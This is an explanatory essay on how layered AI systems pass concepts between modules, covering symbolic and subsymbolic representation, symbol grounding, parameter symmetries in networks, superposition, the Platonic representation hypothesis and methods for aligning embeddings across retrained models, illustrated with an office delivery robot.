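# Symbolic and subsymbolic concepts in layered AI systems, and the naming of learned concepts

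## Symbolic concepts, subsymbolic representations and layered systems

In artificial intelligence, a concept is whatever a system uses to treat a class of things or situations alike, whether or not it has a name. Some systems represent concepts as symbols, which are discrete tokens with a stable identity that rules and programs can refer to and combine, such as the word "rook" in a chess program's source code. Neural networks mostly use subsymbolic representations, which are patterns of numbers learned in training. The individual numbers need not stand for anything a person would name. Many systems contain both kinds of concept, and one part has to pass a concept to another. This is easy with a symbol, which can be passed by name, but a learned pattern has no name, and its numbers have no agreed interpretation outside the network that learned it.

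A robot that delivers parcels along the corridors of an office building might have three modules, where a module is a separately identifiable stage of a layered system. The perception module uses camera images to identify what is around the robot, the planning module chooses a route, and the motor module sets the speed of the wheels many times a second. All three need the concept "obstacle", but for different purposes. The perception module has to detect obstacles in the image, the planning module has to route around them, and the motor module has to brake when one is closer than expected. The interface between two modules is the form in which one passes information to the next.

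The word "layer" has two meanings here. The robot's modules are layers of the system, but the perception module is a neural network with layers of its own. A network layer is one step of computation inside a single network, which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The output list for a given input is the layer's activation vector, and for a picture of a cardboard box it may contain several hundred numbers. A feature is a direction or component of these vectors that responds to some property of the input, such as a vertical edge. Neighbouring network layers don't need names for what they pass along, because training adjusts them together, each to the output of the one before. Modules often lack this advantage because different teams build them at different times and replace one without changing the rest.

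### Subsymbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, set out the sense of "subsymbolic" that applies to neural networks. Connectionism models thinking with large networks of simple units. Each unit has a number, its activation, which it computes from the activations of its neighbours and the strengths (weights) of the connections between them. Smolensky called the activity of a single unit a subsymbol. Where a symbolic program has one symbol, a network has a pattern of many subsymbols, and each unit takes part in many patterns. So no single unit stands for "obstacle" the way a word in a program can.

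His example is a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tense. We would ordinarily describe the task using words such as "go" and "went", but the network represented "go" as a large pattern over features like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". These features came from phonetic theory. A network's hidden units, those between input and output, have no such basis, because training never specifies their values.

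Unlike tokens, patterns of this kind can lie close together or far apart. The robot's vectors for a box and a suitcase may be near neighbours, while the tokens "box" and "suitcase" are no closer to each other than "box" and "Tuesday". But many people can access knowledge in words, check its conclusions and apply its rules with little experience. The intuitive skill of a native speaker or a physics expert, which Smolensky wanted networks to model, has none of these advantages. He held that any description of such a skill in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and that only a unit-by-unit description can be exact. If he was right, most names that people give to learned concepts will be approximations. He offered his view as a hypothesis, and thought that a serious empirical test was at least a decade away.

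Researchers who work with ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general framework for simulating human thinking on a computer), use "subsymbolic" differently, to mean numerical quantities attached to symbols, such as an activation value that makes one stored fact easier to retrieve than another. These numbers only affect how an existing symbol is used, whereas Smolensky's networks have no symbols for the numbers to attach to.

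### Grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad listed eight conditions for a symbol system. In summary, explicit rules combine and recombine arbitrary tokens purely by their shape, and the system as a whole can be given a consistent interpretation. The rules don't depend on what the tokens mean, so replacing "obstacle" with "glorp" throughout the robot's planner would not change the routes. Harnad argued that the meaning is in the heads of the people who read the program. He compared the situation to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Grounding solves this problem by connecting a symbol to the inputs or states of the world that it is supposed to stand for.

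Harnad proposed to do this from the bottom up, using two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. An iconic representation is an analog copy of sensory input. A system can discriminate between two views, or tell that they differ and by how much, by superimposing their icons and measuring the mismatch. Icons alone don't let it identify what the views show, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Identification requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features of an icon that reliably separate members of a category from whatever the system might confuse them with. Names attach to categorical representations. In the robot, the camera frame is roughly the icon, the output of a trained detector is roughly the categorical representation, and "obstacle" is the name. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the right features.

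Once some names are grounded, others can be grounded by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse & stripes" alone. Similarly, a robot with grounded tokens for "obstacle" and "moving" can ground "moving obstacle" without training pictures of one. Harnad insisted on this step because he considered labels that never combine into statements an "inert taxonomy" and not yet symbols.

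A layered robot fits his scheme awkwardly because its planner is more or less the kind of autonomous symbolic module he rejected, which engineers connect to cameras and motors. He objected that this picture understates how hard it is to pick out the right objects in the world. An engineer can reasonably reply that the robot need not *mean* anything by "obstacle" as long as it avoids boxes, but the planner's routes will still be no better than the detector that produces the token.

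In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors proposed a conceptual level between symbols and networks. At the symbolic level, he wrote, basic concepts only receive names, which doesn't explain where a new predicate comes from. A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of one or more objects, such as blocked(corridor). At the subconceptual level, that of networks, a system may sort its inputs correctly, but there is no general method for interpreting its dimensions. The conceptual level consists of spaces whose axes are qualities such as weight, temperature or pitch. An object is a point, a property is a region, and objects that are closer together are more similar. For the robot, one might choose height, hardness and speed as the axes. A box is then a point, "obstacle" is a region, and a plastic bag lies near the region's border. That border can shift with experience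 while the token "obstacle" stays the same.

Gärdenfors claimed that these spaces solve the grounding problem, since symbols get their meaning from regions and the outside world matters only for whether a statement is true. This overstates the result, because a region can be well defined inside the robot and still include wet patches on the floor along with the boxes. He also quoted Stewart's blunter reply to Harnad, that linguistic symbols grew out of animal signals and had meaning from the start, so the problem arises only for theorists who first take the meaning away. This may be a good answer for human words, but it does not help much with a token that a program has only recently begun to produce.

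Smolensky and Gärdenfors use the term "conceptual level" differently. Smolensky means the level of words and conscious concepts, which Gärdenfors would call symbolic.

### Three grades of naming

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) considered opacity the most serious limitation of networks, because the knowledge in a network's coefficients is "not accessible outside that net". He expected the specialised parts of a mind to develop their own internal languages, so that the parts in charge of them would have to rely on summaries of what they seem to do. In the robot, perception can pass the planner a bare vector, an anonymous symbol, or a symbol with a meaningful name.

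A bare vector is the activation vector, for example 512 numbers for each patch of floor. It may encode how close an object is, how soft it looks and whether it resembles yesterday's box. If the motor module is a network trained on this perception network's output, it can use all of that information, but the planner's rules cannot. No engineer can write a workable rule such as "if 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, ..., go round it", because the next box gives somewhat different numbers. A retrained perception network may give entirely different ones, since training does not fix what each number represents.

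Now suppose the perception module emits the token `c_17` whenever its vector falls inside a certain region. This is an anonymous symbol, with a stable identity but an uninformative label. (Programs that invent their own functions and predicates produce many of these, with labels like `fn_42` or `inv1`.) The planner can mark `c_17` on its map, count how often it appears in the east corridor, combine it with a token for movement, and learn from the robot's trips that routes through a `c_17` cell end in a stop. The motor module can brake on the same token. If engineers change the camera and retrain the network, the planner's rules stay valid as long as `c_17` still appears for the same things. But nobody can write a sensible rule for `c_17` before looking at cases, and the building's safety manual, which has a page on obstacles, doesn't mention `c_17`.

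A meaningful name, one that shows what the concept stands for, makes that page usable for people and machines that have prior knowledge of the word. If the token is `obstacle`, an engineer can write "never route through an obstacle" on the first day, and a technician can see from the log why the robot stopped. A planner with a language model inside it can use what the model has learned about the word, for instance that a person may step aside but a wall will not. An ordinary planning program processes symbols by their shape, as Harnad said, so it computes the same routes whether the token is `obstacle` or `c_17`.

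A descriptive name can also mislead engineers. Suppose the detector responds to dark shapes on the floor, including shadows. An engineer who finds the label `c_17` has to look at some cases first and will probably notice the shadows. If the label is `obstacle`, the engineer adds the rule from the manual without checking, and the robot stops and waits when it detects a shadow. Whether a concept has a stable identity that another module can refer to is therefore independent of whether its name accurately describes what it stands for.

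Adding a name can be technically trivial. A blog note by Jones, *Subsymbolic?* (2016), gives an example from a learning program called Asa H, which stores the concept of a collision as a vector with the components "sense near", "bump" and "decelerate". Teaching it the word adds the sound "collision" as another component and leaves the rest of the pattern intact. This is easier than the robot's case, though, because "bump" and "decelerate" are already readable and the 512 numbers are not. Jones also asked how many of the program's concepts should get names. He thought that certainly not all the larger ones should, so somebody has to choose which ones to name.

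### The dispute over whether networks need symbols

Researchers have argued for decades over whether a thinking system needs internal symbols. The classical view models thought as the manipulation of symbols by rule. Smolensky credited this view to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976), among others. Fodor and Pylyshyn made its best-known defence against connectionist networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They granted that both camps believe in mental representations, but argued that only the classical view requires representations with a combinatorial structure, in which complex expressions have simpler ones as parts.

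Fodor and Pylyshyn infer the mechanism of thought from people's behaviour. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system necessarily has this ability because it builds both sentences from the same tokens with the same rule, whereas a network that learns from examples might master one and fail on the other. People can also produce and understand a seemingly unlimited number of new sentences from a finite stock of words. Some critics built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, and others pointed out that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. Minsky thought it was a mistake to choose between networks and logical systems, because networks reason badly, logical systems handle approximation and analogy badly, and a capable machine would need both.

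Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) revisited the question with newer evidence in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Large language models can combine familiar parts in new ways. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early model, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Meta-learning, which trains a network on a long series of small learning problems to practise generalising, has produced networks that learn and combine rules much as people do. If systems without built-in symbols behave this way, the same behaviour in people no longer shows that human minds rely on symbols.

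Symbolic systems may still describe something real, and here Griffiths and colleagues use a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. His computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, while his algorithmic level covers the processes and representations the system uses to solve it. Logic or grammar can be the right account of the problem even when the mechanism is a network that approximates the solution. For instance, the robot's motor network might follow the rule "enter free cells only" almost perfectly without containing a token for "free".

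Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that symbols are unnecessary. They concede that small changes in capitalisation or spelling can still alter a language model's behaviour in ways that look piecemeal. They also point out that networks show these abilities after training on natural language, computer code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems produced. And they leave open the possibility that some networks implement symbol processing internally. Studies of language models have found components that copy items from the input largely without regard to content, which is at least a step towards symbol processing. The old behavioural evidence is therefore no longer convincing, but how networks produce these abilities is still unknown.

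Silver and Mitchell take a similar position in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*. They hypothesise that symbols describe subsymbolic processes at a higher level and are not the building blocks of thought. In their account, symbols also let an agent explain its thinking to itself and to others, and constrain what it infers and learns next.

This dispute matters less for a layered system than one might expect. Even if the perception network has no internal symbols, a planner written by another team still needs something to refer to, because the modules are built separately. That need would largely disappear if engineers trained the whole robot as one network, from camera to wheels, but they would then have no token to read in the log when the robot stops in an empty corridor.

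## Why a learned representation has no fixed name

The robot's activation vectors can change completely when engineers retrain its perception network, because training corrects a network only through its outputs. Many sets of internal numbers produce the same outputs, so training does not determine which component stands for "obstacle".

### One output from many sets of numbers

Let h be the activation vector of one network layer and V the weights of the next, so that the output is Vh. Choose any invertible matrix R, which means that another matrix, R⁻¹, undoes what R does. Now replace h with h′ = Rh and V with V′ = VR⁻¹. The new output is

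V′h′ = VR⁻¹Rh = Vh

for every possible input. Producing h′ is no harder than producing h. If the earlier network layer computes h = Wx from its input x, then a layer with weights RW computes Rh. The two networks have different weights and different activation vectors, but nobody could tell them apart from their inputs and outputs.

Suppose the robot's network has only two units. Unit 1 responds to obstacles and unit 2 to shiny floors, and a certain image gives h = (3, 1). The next layer has weights V = (2, −1) and computes a braking score of 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. If R swaps the two units, h′ = (1, 3) and V′ = (−1, 2), and the score is still 5. But suppose another team's planner rule reads unit 1 directly and counts any value above 2 as an obstacle. After the swap, the rule receives 1 instead of 3, so the planner sends the robot through the box.

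A 45-degree rotation is harder to repair than a swap, which is fairly easy to fix once somebody notices it. The rotation gives h′ ≈ (1.41, 2.83) and V′ ≈ (2.12, 0.71), and the score is again 5. Unit 1 now holds the obstacle value minus the shine value, divided by √2, and unit 2 holds their sum, divided by √2. Neither unit has kept its old meaning, and the planner's rule fails again because 1.41 is below 2. Adding the two units and dividing by √2 still recovers the obstacle value, 3. But that value now lies along a diagonal instead of an axis, and finding the diagonal requires knowing R or having examples from which to work it out.

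Which version a network learns depends on its random starting weights and the details of training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved this in *From Plato to Aristotle* for a linear autoencoder, a very simple network that compresses its input and rebuilds it using only matrix multiplication. In that network, the training procedure determines R. If R stretches some directions more than others, it also changes the distances between activation vectors, so inputs that are similar in one run may not be in another.

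### Freedoms in ReLU networks and transformers

The derivation assumed that network layers only multiply by matrices. Most networks also apply a nonlinearity, a function that acts on each unit separately, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With a ReLU, the trick works only if applying R before it gives the same result as applying R afterwards, and few matrices have this property.

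Reordering the units leaves the output unchanged if the outgoing weights are reordered to match, because the ReLU treats every unit alike. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the short proof. Positive rescaling also preserves the output, for example when a unit's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10. A rotation generally changes the output, even when the outgoing weights are adjusted to undo it. Suppose the two units receive 3 and −1. The ReLU turns this into (3, 0), and the original outgoing weights V give 6. With the rotation first, the units receive about 2.83 and 1.41. The ReLU leaves these positive values unchanged, and the adjusted weights V′ give 7.

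*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that a ReLU layer with d units therefore has d! possible orderings and d independent scale factors. For the robot's 512 numbers, d! has 1,167 digits. Some deeper ReLU networks have additional symmetries, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports that networks of depth 2 have none. This freedom is still more limited than in the purely linear case, because if one unit responds to obstacles, a single unit still does so after reordering and rescaling. But that unit's position and scale are arbitrary, so the planner cannot safely rely on unit 1 or on a threshold of 2.

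The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, also allows rotations. Its residual stream is a running vector for each word or word fragment in the text, and every block of the network reads from this vector and adds a result to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews why the stream can be rotated. Suppose a block computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinearity, and let Q be a rotation and Qᵀ the matrix that undoes it. We can replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The input to σ is still W_in x, so the block's hidden units don't change and its output becomes QF(x). The updated stream is then Q(x + F(x)), which is the old result in rotated coordinates. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation has to be applied across all the matrices that read from or write to the stream.

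The stream also passes through normalisation steps that keep its values in a convenient range. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which changes of coordinates each type of normalisation allows. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division is compatible with any rotation, but unequal gains are not, so while the gains stay in place, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs individually. Once an engineer folds the gains into the neighbouring weights, every rotation is allowed. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which leaves only reordering and flipping all the signs at once. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm, which makes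 the rotations available there too.

So coordinate 17 of one language model can equal coordinate 203 of another with its sign flipped, while both models compute the same function. Sweeney tested the effect of such differences by taking weight changes that adapt the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to judging whether a film review is positive, and moving them to a copy of the model with relabelled coordinates. Accuracy was 0.945 before the move and 0.944 after it with the correct order and signs. With the correct order but no sign flips, it fell to 0.523, about the same as without any weight changes.

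Training does not always scramble the coordinates. Models that developers trained further from a common base kept between 96.2% and 100% of the base's coordinates in place. Between separate training runs, such as those behind Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no reordering with sign flips matched the coordinates across the whole stream, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable counterpart in the other model. These figures come from one author's preprint and mostly from small language models. If they carry over to the robot, a short round of extra training on new camera images is much less likely to break the planner's rule than retraining from scratch.

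### Several concepts in one unit

So far each concept has had its own direction, at right angles to the others, and the only problem was finding it. But a network may have to represent more concepts than it has units. It can do this by superposition, in which concepts have overlapping directions and one unit helps represent several of them.

Two units can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. Let "obstacle" be (1, 0), "person" (−0.5, 0.87) and "wet floor" (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, the next network layer multiplies the activation vector by that concept's direction, component by component, and adds up the results. If only a person is in view, the reading is 1 for "person" and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. If a person and an obstacle appear together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts read 0.5 when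 they should read 1. The arrangement therefore becomes less reliable the more often the concepts occur together.

Any one-word name for unit 1 in this network would be wrong, because its value is 1 for an obstacle and −0.5 for a person or a wet floor. Rotating the axes doesn't help, since two axes cannot line up with three directions. Superposition is therefore a separate problem from the symmetries. Even if everyone agreed on a coordinate system, the coordinates would not correspond to concepts one by one. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the overlapping directions by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

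### Patterns that change with their context

A concept's pattern may also vary from one occurrence to the next. Smolensky (1988) illustrated this with a suggestion that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had made in a 1984 debate: to find a network's representation of coffee, subtract its representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Suppose the units stand for features such as "upright container with a handle", "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The subtraction removes the container and leaves the other three features, which together represent coffee in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would give a different pattern. The porcelain feature also depends on both the coffee and the cup, so the whole representation does not divide cleanly into a coffee part and a cup part.

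In a symbolic program, the token "coffee" is the same everywhere, and its context is the other tokens around it. Smolensky argued that in a network, the context is part of the pattern that represents coffee and changes the pattern's components. Similarly, the robot's vectors for a box on a trolley and a box against a wall may differ in how they represent the box itself, not just its surroundings. If an engineer labels one of these vectors "box", the label may not fit the other.

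Smolensky thought such patterns were useful despite the variation. The coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and in his view what they share plays almost the same role in a network as the identical token does in a program. A detector trained on boxes in many settings can rely on what the patterns have in common, but a single example or a single subtraction is misleading.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

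Training a network to keep its concepts apart from the start might avoid these difficulties, but no method can guarantee this separation for arbitrary data if it learns from the data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if a change in one of the factors behind the data, such as the height of an object in an image, changes only one component of the representation.

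Their theorem assumes that there are at least two factors, that the factors are statistically independent, and that the learner is given only the images x that the factors z generate. Under these conditions, infinitely many reversible functions f turn z into a new set of factors, f(z), with the same probability distribution, although every new factor depends on every old one. Each set can generate the same images with the same frequencies. A representation that separates the factors in z mixes those in f(z), and nothing in the images shows which set is the real one.

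The easiest case is two normally distributed factors. Suppose the height and speed of the objects in the corridor are independent and standard normal. The 45-degree rotation turns them into (height − speed)/√2 and (height + speed)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. A world built from these two quantities could produce exactly the same footage. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution, by using a different f. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with unlimited data, so more footage would not help.

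Locatello and colleagues also tested methods of the time. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with 50 random seeds for every configuration. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers also couldn't pick out the well-disentangled models without looking at the true factors. The image sets were simple and the methods are now old, so this experiment is weaker evidence about current networks than the theorem is.

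There are several ways around the theorem, all of which add information. The most direct is to label some of the data, for example by marking the frames that contain an obstacle. A learner can also use known relations between samples. In a video, most objects in one frame are still there in the next, and in a pair of frames taken before and after someone switches on the light, only the lighting differs. A third way is to use an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data. If the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-normal factors, classical independent component analysis can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. Camera images are not linear mixtures of heights and speeds, and this guarantee generally fails for nonlinear mixtures.

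Even with perfect disentanglement, the components would have no names. The robot would have one component for obstacles, but a person would still have to look at some labelled frames to find out which of the 512 it is.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

All these arguments concern what can happen, but in practice networks may settle on much the same representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they increasingly do. As vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between inputs in more similar ways, even when one model receives images and the other captions. The researchers hypothesized that both approach a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality.

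Two representations can have the same distances between objects but different coordinates for them. Suppose the robot's box is at (3, 1) and a suitcase is at (1, 2), so they are √5 apart. They are still √5 apart after the swap, at (1, 3) and (2, 1), and after the rotation, at about (1.41, 2.83) and (−0.71, 2.12). Shi and colleagues explain that the measures researchers use in this debate all depend on the inner products between a network's activation vectors. A rotation doesn't change inner products, so two networks could get a perfect score on these measures and still have no unit in common.

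Researchers still disagree about how similar the geometry is. The main test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. It finds each image's 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model, then measures the fraction they share. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models, where chance would give about 0.01. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million samples, the overlap fell to 0.008. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours of a car image may show cars in the same pose, while those of its caption describe the same make of car. The neighbours found by two vision models continued to match. Koepke and colleagues concluded that images and text share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. The size of the drop overstates the disagreement,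 because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a dense collection. When the neighbourhood was 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models get higher similarity scores even for unrelated inputs. This is partly because their vectors are longer and partly because researchers report the best match among all layers, and larger models have more layers to choose from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, measured the score that remained, and counted only the part of the original score above it. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities among the inputs at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They proposed that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but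 not on a common global geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement is also global. For each model, it linked all the inputs into one tree with the shortest possible total length, and it found that the trees of vision and language models overlap too. Shi and colleagues showed that about 88% of the shared links join nearest neighbours, so the overlap is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. The test of distances by You, Jang and colleagues is more informative. It gave each shared neighbour less weight the more the two models disagreed about how far away it was. When a 10% mismatch cut the weight by about 60%, 39% of the original score remained, and when a 1% mismatch cut it by that much, about 6% remained.

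Some of the similarity may come from shared architecture rather than learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on centred kernel alignment, while trained ones scored only 0.612. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. Gröger and colleagues reported that the trend towards global convergence disappeared, but Shi and colleagues consider the question open because the disappearance can result from how Gröger's team calibrated the best match across network layers. There is therefore good evidence for shared neighbourhoods, at least coarse ones, and much less for shared distances.

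Theory gives some reason to expect learned representations to converge, but does not guarantee it. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) presents a solvable model of purely linear networks in which separately trained networks can learn perfectly matching representations. Most of the weight settings with the lowest possible error do not produce matching representations, so any convergence in this model depends on how training moves through the possible solutions, not on low error alone.

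Individual units in different networks sometimes correspond. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2023 on "Rosetta Neurons", units for similar visual concepts that recur in vision models with different architectures and training data. An engineer would still have to locate them in each network, but similar geometry makes this easier. If two perception networks of the same width had identical inner products for every pair of inputs, a single rotation, possibly with a reflection, would convert the vectors of one into those of the other. Engineers could estimate that transformation by running the same images through both networks. Methods for aligning networks use this relationship, and they work less well the more the two geometries differ.

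## Passing unnamed vectors from one module to another

A vector can cross an interface without a name if the sender and receiver use the same coordinates. Training leaves the coordinates arbitrary, so engineers have to make them match. They can train the two modules together, so the receiver learns whatever code the sender produces. If the modules already exist, engineers need an adapter, a map that converts the sender's activation vectors into a form the receiver can use.

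### Training both modules together

Suppose engineers connect the robot's perception network directly to its motor network and train the pair on recorded trips. When the wheel speed is wrong, the training procedure works out how much each weight in the motor network contributed to the error, then continues backwards across the interface and does the same for the perception network. Each correction adjusts both networks, so the 512 numbers passed between them come to encode whatever information helps with braking, in coordinates that suit this particular pair. Nobody has to define "obstacle", but the engineers need access to the weights of both networks and examples of the whole task, and the rule-based planner can't be included. To use the same vectors in a third module later, they have to train that module on them or build an adapter.

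Two modules can also stop using a vector in the same way while they are learning. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error with a reward for success, and its hierarchical form splits the controller into two levels. The higher level sets a goal every few steps, and the lower level gets a reward for reaching it. If the goal is a learned vector, its practical meaning is whatever the lower level does in response, which changes as the lower level learns. A stored record may show that goal g made the robot turn left into a wall. If the lower level now responds to g by driving straight, training the higher level on that record would teach it the wrong effect of g.

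Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by relabelling old records. For each stored stretch of movement, their system, HIRO, considers ten possible goals: the original one, the change of position that actually resulted, and eight random variations on that change. It computes how likely the current lower level would be to produce the recorded movements under each goal, then writes the goal that makes them most likely into the record. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared relabelling methods on a simulated maze. Relabelling sped up learning, and HIRO's method did better than one based on hindsight.

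HIRO also doesn't use learned goal vectors. Its goals are desired changes in the position of the simulated robot's body and limbs. Nachum and colleagues reported substantially better results with these goals than with goals expressed in a learned space, which some earlier systems used. Because the simulator defines each coordinate, retraining the lower level affects how well it reaches a goal but not what the goal means.

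### Replacing one module

In a photo search engine, an embedding model turns each picture into a vector, called its embedding, and an index stores these vectors. To answer a query, the engine embeds the query picture with the same model and looks for the nearest stored vectors. When the operators upgrade the model, the index still contains vectors from the old one, so they have to run every stored picture, possibly billions of them, through the new model. Engineers call this backfilling.

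Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, tested face recognition with and without backfilling. When they used the old model for both the searches and the index, 59.3% of searches found the right person at a fixed rate of false alarms. When they searched the old index with a better model, trained independently on twice as many people, the figure was 0.0%. It was 76.9% after they backfilled the index by recomputing it with the new model.

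Their remedy, backward-compatible training, reuses the old model's classifier. This is the final stage that the old model used during training to tell people apart, and its weights contain one vector per person. The new model is trained to minimise

L(new classifier, new embeddings) + λ L(old classifier, new embeddings),

where L measures classification errors and λ sets the weight of the second term. The old classifier stays frozen, so the second term is small only if the new model puts each person's pictures roughly where the old classifier expects them. The shared anchor is therefore a list of labelled identities. New queries against the old index now succeeded in 67.2% to 70.7% of searches, depending on how the researchers handled people who were missing from the old data. A more obvious remedy, penalising the distance between the old and new embeddings of the same picture, reached only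 0.5%.

A third model trained to match the second also worked with the first model's index. Compatibility failed when the researchers added a ReLU after the new embeddings, and also when the old and new models used very different training losses. Independent retraining did less damage in a smaller test on recognising pedestrians than in the face test. An unaligned pair of models still scored 26.7, against 42.9 for the old model alone.

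The new model also loses some accuracy. With a fully recomputed index, backward-compatible models found the right person in about 74% of searches, compared with 76.9% for the unconstrained model. Shen and colleagues considered this loss minimal, but Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, argued that the constraint can significantly hinder the new model. They store extra information with each old vector and later learn a map from old vectors to new ones, which leaves the new model's training unchanged. *FastFill* (2023) combines such a map with gradual backfilling and shows that the order in which the pictures are recomputed affects how soon accuracy improves. If the old model could not distinguish two classes, matching it exactly makes the new model worse at distinguishing them, so *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing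 Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) shifts the old positions before using them as targets.

The robot's engineers have the same choice when they retrain its perception network. They can train the new network to use the coordinates that the planner's rule expects, or let it learn its own coordinates and convert its vectors afterwards.

### Fitting a rotation to paired examples

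The simplest adapter is a rotation, which engineers estimate from pictures that both networks have processed. Let gᵢ be the new network's vector for picture i, and hᵢ the old network's vector for the same picture. They look for the orthogonal matrix Q (one that preserves lengths and angles) that minimises

Σ ‖Q gᵢ − hᵢ‖².

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a formula solves without training. The products hᵢgᵢᵀ sum to a matrix M. Singular value decomposition factors M as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D only stretches along the axes. Dropping D gives the solution, Q = UVᵀ.

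In the two-unit example from the previous section, the old vectors for the box and the suitcase were (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the rotated network produced (1.41, 2.83) and (−0.71, 2.12). The rows of M are (3.54, 10.61) and (0, 7.07), and the rows of Q are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Multiplying Q by the new vector for the box gives (3, 1) again, so the planner's rule about unit 1 works as before.

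The set of pairs is the anchor. If each vector has 512 numbers, determining the rotation takes about 512 independent pairs, and more if the vectors are noisy. If one network stretches the space relative to the other, no rotation fits exactly. An unrestricted linear map can fit the pairs more closely, but it may distort the distances between vectors.

Translation researchers have long used linear maps to connect the word vectors of two languages. According to *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018), most of these methods took their word pairs from a bilingual dictionary, typically with a few thousand entries. So the researchers used names to align the vectors.

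### Describing a vector by its similarity to reference examples

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map by choosing a fixed set of reference inputs, which they call anchors, and replacing each vector with its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.

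Suppose the robot's engineers use the suitcase and a patch of shiny floor as anchors, with old vectors (1, 2) and (0, 1). The box at (3, 1) has a similarity of 5/(√10·√5) ≈ 0.71 to the first and 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 to the second, so its relative representation is (0.71, 0.32). The 45-degree rotation changes all three vectors but not the relative representation. But the relative representation doesn't preserve length. A vector of (6, 2) would give the same two numbers, so if a larger value means a closer obstacle, the motor module no longer receives information about how close the obstacle is.

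Both networks must process the same anchors, or matched ones such as a product review and its translation. The method also assumes that the angles between vectors are the same in separately trained networks. Moschella and colleagues tested the method on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 random anchor words. It raised the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors from 0.01 to 0.86. The overlap between a word's nearest neighbours in the two sets was only 0.34 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fits the mixed evidence on how far networks share their finer geometry.

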